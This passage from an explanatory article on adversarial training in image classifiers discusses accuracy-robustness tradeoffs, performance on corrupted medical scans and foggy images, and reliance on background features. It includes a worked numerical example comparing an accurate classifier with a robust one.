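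Improvement in both standard and robust accuracy can't show that the cost will eventually reach zero. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, a tradeoff is unavoidable when the strong feature is 95% reliable, yet a classifier with 95.76% standard accuracy may still have up to 80.6% robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 result would therefore be possible even under that tradeoff. Higher combinations are impossible in the model, since 99.7% standard accuracy would limit robust accuracy to 5.7%. Researchers working on data of that kind could improve both measures for years before they reached the limit.

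Accuracy and robustness can also conflict when the accuracy gap is small. Training on adversarial images can raise accuracy on natural ones, as AdvProp showed, and this gain may offset some of the accuracy a network loses by ignoring fragile features. Measuring the loss of accuracy properly would require training the same network on the same images for the same length of time, with and without attacks, and tuning both versions equally well. Leaderboards seldom include such pairs. A gap that stopped shrinking would be equally hard to interpret, because the cause could be too little data or computation rather than a conflict.

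### Accuracy when the images change

When test images come from a different distribution than the training images, a robust network is sometimes more accurate than an ordinary one. Besides the tissue slides described earlier, Mouton and colleagues tested networks on retinal scans that they had blurred, compressed or otherwise corrupted. On these scans, the ordinary network had a balanced accuracy of 27.72% and the adversarially trained network had 60.90%, although the ordinary network was about 10 points better on unmodified scans. Adversarial training improved performance on corrupted images in four of the five medical tasks, with chest X-rays the exception.

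The advantage of adversarial training on corrupted images depends on the type of corruption. Croce and colleagues note that it helps on average across a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In heavy fog, however, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly.

Background changes can hurt robust networks too. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on five datasets. The adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds, which often correlate with a class in the training images but aren't part of the object. Moayeri and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear problem, that ℓ2 adversarial training increases reliance on such spurious features.

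These findings are compatible because adversarial training favours features that are large compared with the perturbation budget, whether or not they belong to the object. Suppose a fur texture feature averages +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a background feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The fur feature is more reliable, but the background feature is harder for an attacker to reverse.

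The most accurate classifier gives the fur a weight of 7.5 and the background a weight of 1. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, the formula for Gaussian classes in the section on forced tradeoffs gives weights of about 0.66 and 0.71, so the robust classifier relies on the background far more. Their accuracy under different changes is:

| Test images | Most accurate classifier | Most robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
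| Unchanged | 96.4% | 89.6% |
| Attacked, ℓ2 0.4 | 54.9% | 76.4% |
| Random noise with standard deviation 0.5 on each feature | 78.1% | 85.2% |
| Backgrounds swapped between cats and dogs | 75.6% | 24.0% |

Noise hides the faint fur texture, so it does more harm to the classifier that depends on that texture. Swapping the backgrounds leaves the fur intact but causes the robust classifier to misclassify most pictures.

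The medical tests covered only changes of the first kind. Mouton and colleagues did not test images from independent sources, such as another hospital, where large visible features might differ as well. They also did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, and doing so could have reduced the robust networks' advantage.
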